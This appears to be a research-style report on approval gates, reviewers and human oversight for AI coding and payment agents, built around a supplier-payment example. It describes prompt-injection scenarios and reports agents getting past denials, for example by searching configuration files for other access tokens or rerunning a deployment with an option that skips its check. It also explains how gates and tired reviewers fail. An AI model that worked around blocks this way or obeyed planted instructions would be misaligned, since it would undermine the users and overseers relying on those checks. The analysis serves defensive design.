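Auto-review is optional. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks the user for approval.

### Trajectory Labs' comparison

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios 10 times each per model. Each scenario contained text planted to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or help steal credentials. Anthropic published the results in August.

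| Agent's model | Attacks succeeding, no reviewer | Attacks succeeding, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode did much better than Codex, but most of the gap comes from the agents' own models. Even without a reviewer, only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test therefore doesn't show whether that classifier judges better than Codex's reviewer.

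It is more informative about Codex, where the share of successful attacks fell by about two-thirds. The reviewer may not have caused the whole drop, though. The runs without the reviewer used Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may have stopped some of the attacks in the runs with the reviewer.

Repeating a scenario 10 times tests the same weakness, so 720 attempts provide less evidence than 720 different scenarios would. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers also connected both products to the same browser tools, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic notes that this could change the result.

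### Showing the judge what a command does

All these reviewers decide before the command runs, mostly from text. The text of a shell command may reveal very little about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

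Their system, CAPER, lets the approving model find out what the command does before deciding:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there, records what the operating system does, and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
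4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The command does run before the decision, but until the model allows it, its effects stay in a container that CAPER can restore.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary programming requests that can easily end in harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they made by extending an existing benchmark, has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also destroys a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

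| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with Claude Code's own rules and classifier instructions, but ran the classifier on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash. The auto mode row therefore doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The CAPER runs also used gpt-5.6-luna for the approver and GLM-5.3-Flash for the agent, so the comparison between the methods is fair. The numbers depend on how often the agent attempts something harmful, so they are not miss rates.

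Wu and colleagues then varied only what CAPER's approver received:

| Approver's input | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approver could reduce harm only by blocking most commands of this kind, including the harmless ones. Predictions reduced harm further, but the approver was just as likely to block harmless commands. The observed effects let it tell harmful commands from harmless ones. In one task, `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command.

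Evidence doesn't compensate for a weak approver. When a weaker model was the approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

CAPER's approvals take a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The sandbox adds roughly half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. On SABER, the average task cost 1.9 cents with CAPER and 0.6 cents with no approver. Most of the difference is the cost of the judging model, since the same approver without the report cost 1.7 cents. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% with no approver.

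The method fits coding better than payments. If the agent ran the month-end script under CAPER, the attempt to connect to the bank would fail and appear in the report, and no money would move. But if the approver then allowed the script, CAPER would keep the result of that one run, so a legitimate payment wouldn't go out either. A harmful program could also delay its actions or behave well when it detects a sandbox. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to CAPER. Wu and colleagues also revised SABER's scoring to remove false alarms, but CAPER had the lowest harm under the original scoring too, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

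### Which decisions to give to a model

With semantic governance policies, a company can write its rules in ordinary English, and a language model applies them as written. Google Cloud checks each proposed call against what the user asked for and against the company's rules, and the call has to pass both checks. Agent Gateway enforces the decision by replacing a denied call with a message before the model's response reaches the agent.

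Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an agent for a finance team. Before the earnings announcement, a rule lets the agent send quarterly results only to company addresses. An email to the controller passes, but one to an outside investor fails. When hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete draft forecasts, the deletion fails the first check because the user didn't ask for it. Ordinary software could check the addresses, but it would have trouble recognizing quarterly results in prose.

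Other examples in Google's documentation don't need a model, such as a rule that denies automated refunds above $75. Cedar can enforce that limit by checking the `amount` argument, and it returns the same answer every time, whereas Google warns that its model's verdicts may vary. Using a model for this rule adds a chance of error, and the only advantage is that nobody has to write code.

Google recommends a dry run before enforcement, but its overview gives no error rates. A dry run can reveal false blocks quickly, but missed dangerous actions are much harder to measure. To estimate a 17% miss rate to within five percentage points, a company would need about 217 dangerous actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would have to examine about 217,000 actions to find that many. Google also doesn't evaluate responses that the model streams to the agent piece by piece, so these bypass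 the check.

Fixing a model can make it fail on cases it used to handle correctly. When Anthropic improved its classifier after Apollo's first test, the classifier began to miss some attacks it had previously caught. Every change to a model's instructions therefore needs a new test on the old cases. In Cedar, by contrast, adding a forbid policy can never allow a call that was denied before. However, a model may recognize a danger that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Outside researchers have since reported harmful actions getting past model-based reviewers.

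A model can also lose an instruction that would persist as a rule. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, so it may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule. Anthropic's "hard denies", which the user's consent can't override, don't give the same guarantee, because the classifier has to recognize that an action sends data outside before it can refuse it.

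A company can run the written rules first and give the model only the calls they allow. The rules still enforce the $10,000 limit exactly, and the model can refuse a $9,400 payment that the employee never requested. If the model wrongly allows that payment, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone. The company can be worse off if the model replaces a person who was checking carefully. Anthropic calls that arguably a regression, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

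## What happens after allow, deny or hold?

After the rules or a model return an outcome, the harness must follow a separate procedure for each one. For example, the bank may not confirm an allowed payment, the agent may retry a denied payment in another form, and a held payment may be out of date by the time someone approves it.

### An allowed payment with no reply

Suppose the harness sends the bank an allowed payment of $640 to a supplier and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have rejected it, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. All three produce the same timeout. If the harness simply sends the payment again and the bank had already paid, the supplier gets $1,280.

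As with the daily limit, the retry needs the same identifier as the original. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness generates an identifier for the payment. It stores the identifier with the supplier, the amount and the version of the grant under which the agent is acting.
2. It sends the identifier to the bank with the payment.
3. After a timeout, it sends the same request again with the same identifier.
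4. If the bank has already processed a payment with that identifier, it does not pay again.

The bank has to support this. Even then, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a service may reject duplicates without reporting what happened to the original. The harness could then rule out a double payment, but it could not determine whether the supplier had been paid at all. It has to query the bank about the first request or wait for a record such as an account statement. Until then, the payment needs an "unknown" status in the log, because marking it "succeeded" or "failed" would be a guess.

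The identifier doesn't help if the agent reacts to the timeout by splitting the payment into several new ones. To prevent this, the harness could tie the identifier to the invoice and refuse any further payment on it until the first payment's outcome is known. This would sometimes delay a legitimate second instalment, which seems a minor drawback.

If the company pays the supplier twice, it can ask for the money back. Distributed systems often rely on such compensating actions, but Zhou and Zhang note that none of them can undo a disclosure to an outsider.

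### What a denied agent does next

After a denial, the harness can end the run or return the refusal to the model and let it continue. Ending the run is simple, but then every false block stops harmless work. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% in March, a harmless session of 250 calls would have about a 63% chance of ending early, if the errors are independent.

Claude Code and Codex therefore both return the denial with a reason and tell the agent to look for a safer path and not work around the block. Agents sometimes try workarounds, which may be why the instruction is there. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

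The instruction is only text in the model's input, so both products also limit how often an agent can be refused.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user interface | Codex warns the user and aborts the turn |

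Codex's overall limit is ten denials in fifty reviews, while auto mode's is a fixed total of 20 denials. Codex also counts denials in a row, but according to OpenAI, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets that count. An agent refused once in every six reviews would therefore never reach either Codex limit, however long the turn lasted. Auto mode would stop the same agent after about 120 reviewed actions. But auto mode's fixed total can also stop a long harmless session, since at a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would build up over about 5,000 calls. Neither product weights denials by severity, so three mistaken refusals in a row of a harmless command stop the run, but a single refused attempt to send out passwords does not.

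Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial "in more than half of cases". They don't say how many cases this figure covers or who judged the solutions acceptable. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, four of the seven denials led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user. Some of the denials may have been mistaken, so finding another solution doesn't necessarily mean the agent avoided a danger.

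### Agents under a restrictive policy

An agent may also be refused without being given a reason. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents, each a model paired with a harness, the same 89 command-line tasks under three policies. One policy allowed full access, another removed administrator rights, and the strictest also limited the agents to a fixed list of websites and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced these limits without notifying the agents, and a blocked website returned only an error code.

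For 82 of the tasks, the researchers confirmed that a solution existed even under the strictest policy. The runs on those tasks ended as follows:

| Policy | Success | Out of time | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| All restrictions | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up sooner. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. Under the strictest policy, runs that encountered a blocked website averaged 10.5 blocked requests each.

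Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks. In nearly all the runs, the agent abandoned the blocked approach and built a substitute, for example by compiling its tools from source code. The median cost per run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

These workarounds were legitimate, because the policy permitted every step that succeeded. The same persistence is dangerous when a gate fails to block something it should. It is also wasteful when no permitted solution exists, as with the remaining seven tasks, but the agents were running unattended and had nobody to ask. The study never gave agents reasons for refusals, so it can't show how much effort an explanation would have saved.

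### The hold, state by state

A hold has to keep an action intact while a person decides about it. The $12,400 payment to supplier 118, whose bank details changed this morning, might go through these states:

| State | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| Proposed, 9.40 | The harness attaches the identities of the agent and the employee and looks up the supplier's account. The rule returns "hold". |
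| Suspended, 9.40 | The harness stores the exact call, the account number, an operation identifier and a deadline of 5 p.m. The agent receives the message "pending" and continues with other invoices. |
| Shown, 9.55 | The manager sees the supplier, the account number, the amount, the employee's name and a note that the account changed today. |
| Approved, refused or expired, 10.00 | She approves, and the approval is valid until 1 p.m. A refusal would go back to the agent with her reason. Silence until 5 p.m. would count as a refusal. |
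| Rechecked, noon | Just before the day's payment run, the harness looks up the account again and applies the current rules, with her consent in the record. |
| Executed once, noon | The harness marks the approval as used and sends the payment with its identifier. |

If the supplier's details change again at eleven, the recheck finds an account the manager has never seen. The payment goes back to "suspended", and she gets a new request.

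Let $c_0$ be the call the manager saw and $F_0$ the facts on her screen. At noon the harness has a call $c$, the current facts $F$ and the time $t$. It should release the payment only if

$$c = c_0, \quad F = F_0, \quad t < t_{\text{exp}}, \quad \text{the approval is unused}, \quad D = \text{allow}$$

Here $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the time at which the approval expires, and $D$ is the decision under the rules in force at noon.

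Without the condition $c = c_0$, the agent could get approval for one payment and make another. This could happen by accident if the harness tells the model "approved" and the model gets a digit wrong when it writes the call again, so the harness should run the stored call. The condition $F = F_0$ covers changes that the call doesn't contain, such as a new account behind the name "supplier 118". This condition can't include every fact, because some, such as the company's bank balance, may change by the minute, so somebody has to choose the facts that would have changed the manager's mind.

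The expiry time limits the harm from any fact that nobody thought to include. Single use stops the agent from reusing this month's approval to pay again next month. $D$ detects changes in the policy, such as the company suspending the supplier at half past ten.

A single-use approval still has to allow retries. If the bank doesn't answer, the approval should cover another attempt with the same identifier, because that is the same payment. It should not cover a payment with a new identifier.

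### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Banks in the EU have had to bind approvals to exact payments for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are in at least two ways, such as a password and a phone. The procedure produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds what the regulation calls dynamic linking:

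- the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- the code must be specific to that amount and that payee;
- the code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to;
- any change to either one invalidates the code.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, because a correct code does not protect the payer if the screen showed the wrong payee. According to EU Monitor's copy of the recitals, these rules exist because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. The law does not prescribe a technique, as the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, confirmed when asked where the bank must compute the code.

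These rules correspond to $c = c_0$ and single use in the hold. They don't require the bank to check that the payee is the right one, so a payer who agrees to a fraudster's account gets a valid code for it. A separate rule helps with that. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

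Payments approved as a batch get weaker protection, because the code has to be specific only to the total and the payees. On that wording, the code would remain valid if someone swapped two suppliers' amounts. An agent's approval should therefore list each amount beside its payee.

The regulation is a precedent for the design and may not apply to the accounts agent. Article 17 lets banks skip strong authentication for companies that use dedicated payment processes, if the authorities are satisfied that these are equally secure. Article 13 lets banks skip it for payments to anyone on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the payer has created. The EU is replacing the directive behind the regulation. The Paypers gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date for Parliament's vote and expects most of the new provisions to apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

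### Pausing and resuming in practice

CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, writes programs that call tools. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA's Tool Approval policies, which take effect after the agent writes a program and before the program runs. The software scans the code for tools on the company's approval list. If it finds one, it pauses the run until it receives explicit approval.

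In the demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and an earlier check blocks the request. The user then rewords it and gets past the check, and the agent writes code to drop a database. Tool Approval pauses that code because the scan examines which tools the code calls, not the user's phrasing.

An administrator can also configure automatic approval, in which case no one decides whether the run resumes. Shlomov and colleagues describe no expiry time and no recheck before the run resumes. They report large gains from CUGA's policies as a whole, with the share of business tasks completed rising from 49.2% to 82.3% for one model. But none of the five policies in the trial that separated them was a Tool Approval. All five gave the agent guidance or warnings about tools, so the gains don't show how well the pause works.

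A harness that waits for hours also has to survive a restart. datallmhub's *Approval gate*, a small open-source library, saves a checkpoint when it pauses and continues from there once someone clicks "approve". In its example, a payment transfer, the message to the reviewer contains the name of the step and a reason. Unless somebody has put the amount and the account in the reason, the reviewer approves the step without seeing which payment it will make.

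Codex has a narrower mechanism for actions that its reviewer has already refused. The user types `/approve` and picks one of up to ten recent denials, which permits one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes through Auto-review again. The reviewer receives notice of the user's override but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This resembles the hold procedure in covering an exact action, allowing a single use and requiring a recheck, but the recheck depends on a model's judgement.

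### What waiting costs

A hold delays the agent even when the action is approved. If a person had taken five minutes over each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the agents would have waited 60 hours in total. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by such interruptions switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, so a company that holds too many actions can end up with less control than one that holds only a few.

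The wait may also block unrelated work. *Agentao* runs nothing until it has gone through every call in a batch, so one held payment would delay nine harmless calls proposed with it. A harness that returns "pending" avoids this, but the model may later treat the payment as sent and tell the employee that the supplier has its money.

The account balance can also change during the wait. Suppose the company has $15,000 in its account and another agent pays $5,000 while the manager is deciding. The $12,400 payment will then bounce even if she approves it. The harness could reserve the $12,400 from the start, but then the $5,000 payment would have to wait for her decision, even though she may say no.

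One specification, from limecloud, includes a default action and an expiry time in each approval request, so whoever writes the policy has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a payment, refusal is the sensible default, since a late invoice usually costs less than a stolen $12,400. But if the agent has asked to cancel an access key that a thief is using, refusing by default lets the thief continue. The choice resembles the one between failing open and failing closed, except that the check is still working when the approver doesn't answer.

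The deadline for answering a request should be separate from how long the answer stays valid. Another small library, ai-tool-guard, gives the reviewer five minutes to answer by default, so a manager in an hour-long meeting would miss most requests sent during it. She could have until the end of the day to answer if her approval expired soon after she gave it.

### Warn, redact, narrow and delay

Some systems offer outcomes between allow and deny.

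| Outcome | What happens to the action | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It runs unchanged, with a warning on the screen or in the log | Nothing |
| Redact | It runs without some of its data | Disclosure of the data removed |
| Narrow | It runs with tighter arguments | Any effect outside the new arguments |
| Delay | It runs later unless someone cancels it | Nothing, unless someone cancels in time |

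According to Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Control Specification, the host may proceed after a "warn" verdict. An "escalate" verdict must go to an approval system, and the action must not run if there isn't one. The documentation also lists a fifth verdict, "transform", which covers redaction and other changes to the call. Microsoft's developer reference requires this verdict to include the changes.

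A reviewer can also narrow a call. In an example from ai-tool-guard's *Approval workflows*, an agent proposes deleting every record in a database. The reviewer instead approves deleting at most 100 records, all marked as tests, and the library runs that version. No rule has evaluated the changed call, so the decision point should check it. The agent also needs to know what ran, or it will report that the database is empty.

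Narrowing suits deletions better than payments. If a gate cut the $12,400 payment to $10,000 to satisfy the limit, the agent would find $2,400 still owed and could pay it separately. The supplier would then get the full amount without the manager's approval.

A delay is a hold that defaults to approval, so the action runs unless someone rejects it before the delay ends. It gives no protection when nobody is available to review the queue.

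### What revocation can still stop

Suppose the company discovers during the day that a fraudster supplied the new account, and it withdraws the agent's authority to pay. The effect depends on how far the payment has progressed. The table applies Zhou and Zhang's account of revocation to this example.

| State of the payment | What withdrawing the agent's authority does |
|---|---|
| Suspended, or approved and waiting | Stops the payment, if the recheck includes the agent's grant |
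| Submitted to the bank | Does not cancel the request; the bank has to stop it |
| Outcome unknown after a timeout | Blocks a retry, but the first attempt may have gone through |
| Paid | Stops later payments; the company has to try to recover this one |

If a manager approves a payment at ten and the grant that allows it is withdrawn at eleven, the withdrawal has no effect on the payment unless the harness rechecks the grant at noon, before sending the money. The harness therefore stores the grant's version with the payment, so it can compare that version with the current one before it sends anything.

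After a timeout, revoking the agent's authority doesn't free the reserved amount. Someone still has to find out from the bank whether the first attempt succeeded.

Data access becomes irreversible earlier, as soon as the agent reads the data. Once the agent has read the salary file, withdrawing its access prevents another read but leaves the figures in its conversation, its notes and any summary it has passed to a subagent. The harness can still control what the agent does with those copies, but if an email with the figures has already reached a supplier, the company can only ask the supplier to delete it.

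## How well do people judge held actions?

The harness's hold on the $12,400 payment only helps if the manager notices that something is wrong. Several 2026 studies measured how often people notice. Most concern coding agents, whose users may face dozens of approval prompts in a session.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic reported the largest of these studies in August. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the routine one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

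| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic published these totals and the figures for commands that only one of them caught. The figures for commands that both caught and that neither caught can be worked out by subtraction.

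The table also gives an idea of what a person adds as a second check behind the classifier. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming.

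Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, they refused it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes the drop to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, fatigue explains only part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain why about five out of six testers failed to refuse the command early on.

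With this many testers, chance matters little, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% is about 11.5% to 15.7%. The test conditions are a bigger concern, because the testers were paid to work on a project that wasn't theirs and faced no consequences for mistakes. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows which folders matter. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

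Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it announced its conclusion before publishing the data. Simon Willison's blog quotes the company's Cat Wu as saying that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for risks such as prompt injection, and that the evaluations would follow "in the coming weeks". The gap is so wide that better conditions probably wouldn't close it for people who click through routine prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about a manager who gets two payment requests a week.

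### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

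These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

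The grader may also make the same mistakes about consent as the classifier. If both treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, the classifier allows the push and the grader doesn't count it as unrequested harm.

Manual mode doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at a command, either. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For nearly all of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything.

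### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, but the rate alone can't establish that, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose 10 prompts in 10,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99.9%. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and, on average, catch 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones. Since careful and careless reviewers can both have high approval rates, the planted command is more informative.

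Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language and contains many things to disagree with, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a change. A person would probably reject more plans than commands even if they paid equal attention to both.

People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from judging each action to watching the agent and stepping in, which is usually too late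 to stop the action that worried them.

### Approval in 290 reports of damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They labelled the causes with help from an agent whose output they reviewed, and a report could have more than one cause. The model's behavior contributed to 168, failures of the harness to 218, and user review to 105.

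In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. One user approved `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. In another report, the prompt showed a long chain of shell commands that was hard to interpret.

The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't file public complaints about prompts that worked. They do show two ways it fails, and each needs a different remedy. Eighty users had turned the prompts off, so a clearer screen would not have helped them. The other users didn't know what `setup.py` was about to do, which showing them fewer prompts would not have fixed.

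### Letting people write the rules

One way to reduce prompts is to have users decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

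The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest, including all seven extra actions, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
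| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of extra actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than the second group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

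Participants approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, so the rules themselves were rarely at fault. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they usually said yes when prompted. Every private-data action in the simulation was an extra one, so "never" would have blocked only extra actions, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants were also prompted about 56 extra actions that they had earlier said they would never want, and they approved 24 of them.

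It isn't clear why this group approved more. The people most opposed to an action had often chosen "never" and so got no prompt, which raises the approval rate among the people who were prompted. But that can't explain the lower overall protection, because the blocked share also includes actions blocked by "never" rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge whether its approvals work by how confident its users feel.

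Even the third group refused a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did, although the actions were milder. The simulation had only 18 actions, described each one in plain language, and lasted about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and the simulation had no real consequences.

### What the approval screen shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better screen helps people judge held actions. In its main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognize the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step in which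 the agent copied the rows.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in total. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
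| Same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quotes the user's restriction and describes what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps. For `report.csv`, it shows that the file was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The description links to the log entries behind it and doesn't label the action a violation.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganized them. Its adjusted effect was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have made no difference. With each of the last two screens, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

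In the payment example, a screen that shows only "supplier 118, $12,400" resembles the first row. The most useful screen would show that the payment goes to an account added this morning from an emailed request, but the manager then depends on the software that wrote that statement. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice when such a statement is wrong. Their volunteers also expected trouble in half of the requests, but the manager might go months without a fraudulent one.

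### When more holds mean less protection

Better screens also take longer to read, and a reviewer's attention is limited. The number of dangerous actions a reviewer catches is the number the gate holds multiplied by the share the reviewer recognizes. A broader gate holds more dangerous actions, but the reviewer may recognize a smaller share of them.

Suppose a session contains three dangerous actions, and the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers. A narrow gate holds ten actions, including two of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 17% of those two, or 0.34 on average. A broad gate holds a hundred actions, including all three dangerous ones, but two of the three come after the fiftieth prompt, when the reviewer's catch rate is 5%. The reviewer then catches $0.17 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.27$ on average. The broad gate requires ten times as many decisions and stops slightly fewer dangerous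 actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off on 125 coding-agent actions. In the simulation, a reviewer who has already judged $\ell$ actions recognizes a dangerous one with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0, \ell - C)\big)$$

$C$ is the reviewer's capacity. When $C$ is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The share of dangerous actions the reviewer recognizes falls to 60% after 45 reviews and never drops below 20%. An automated scorer selects which actions to hold, starting with those it rates riskiest.

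| Capacity | Best share to hold | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Holding every action was always worse than holding about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate held 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it held 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100.

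Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired that way. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far from the 17% that Anthropic measured. A real curve would change the best share of actions to hold, but nobody has measured one for agent approvals in enough detail to set a gate.

### Reviewers who disagree

A company also has to decide which actions a good reviewer should refuse. Turan had three reviewers label each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval, or blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

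$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

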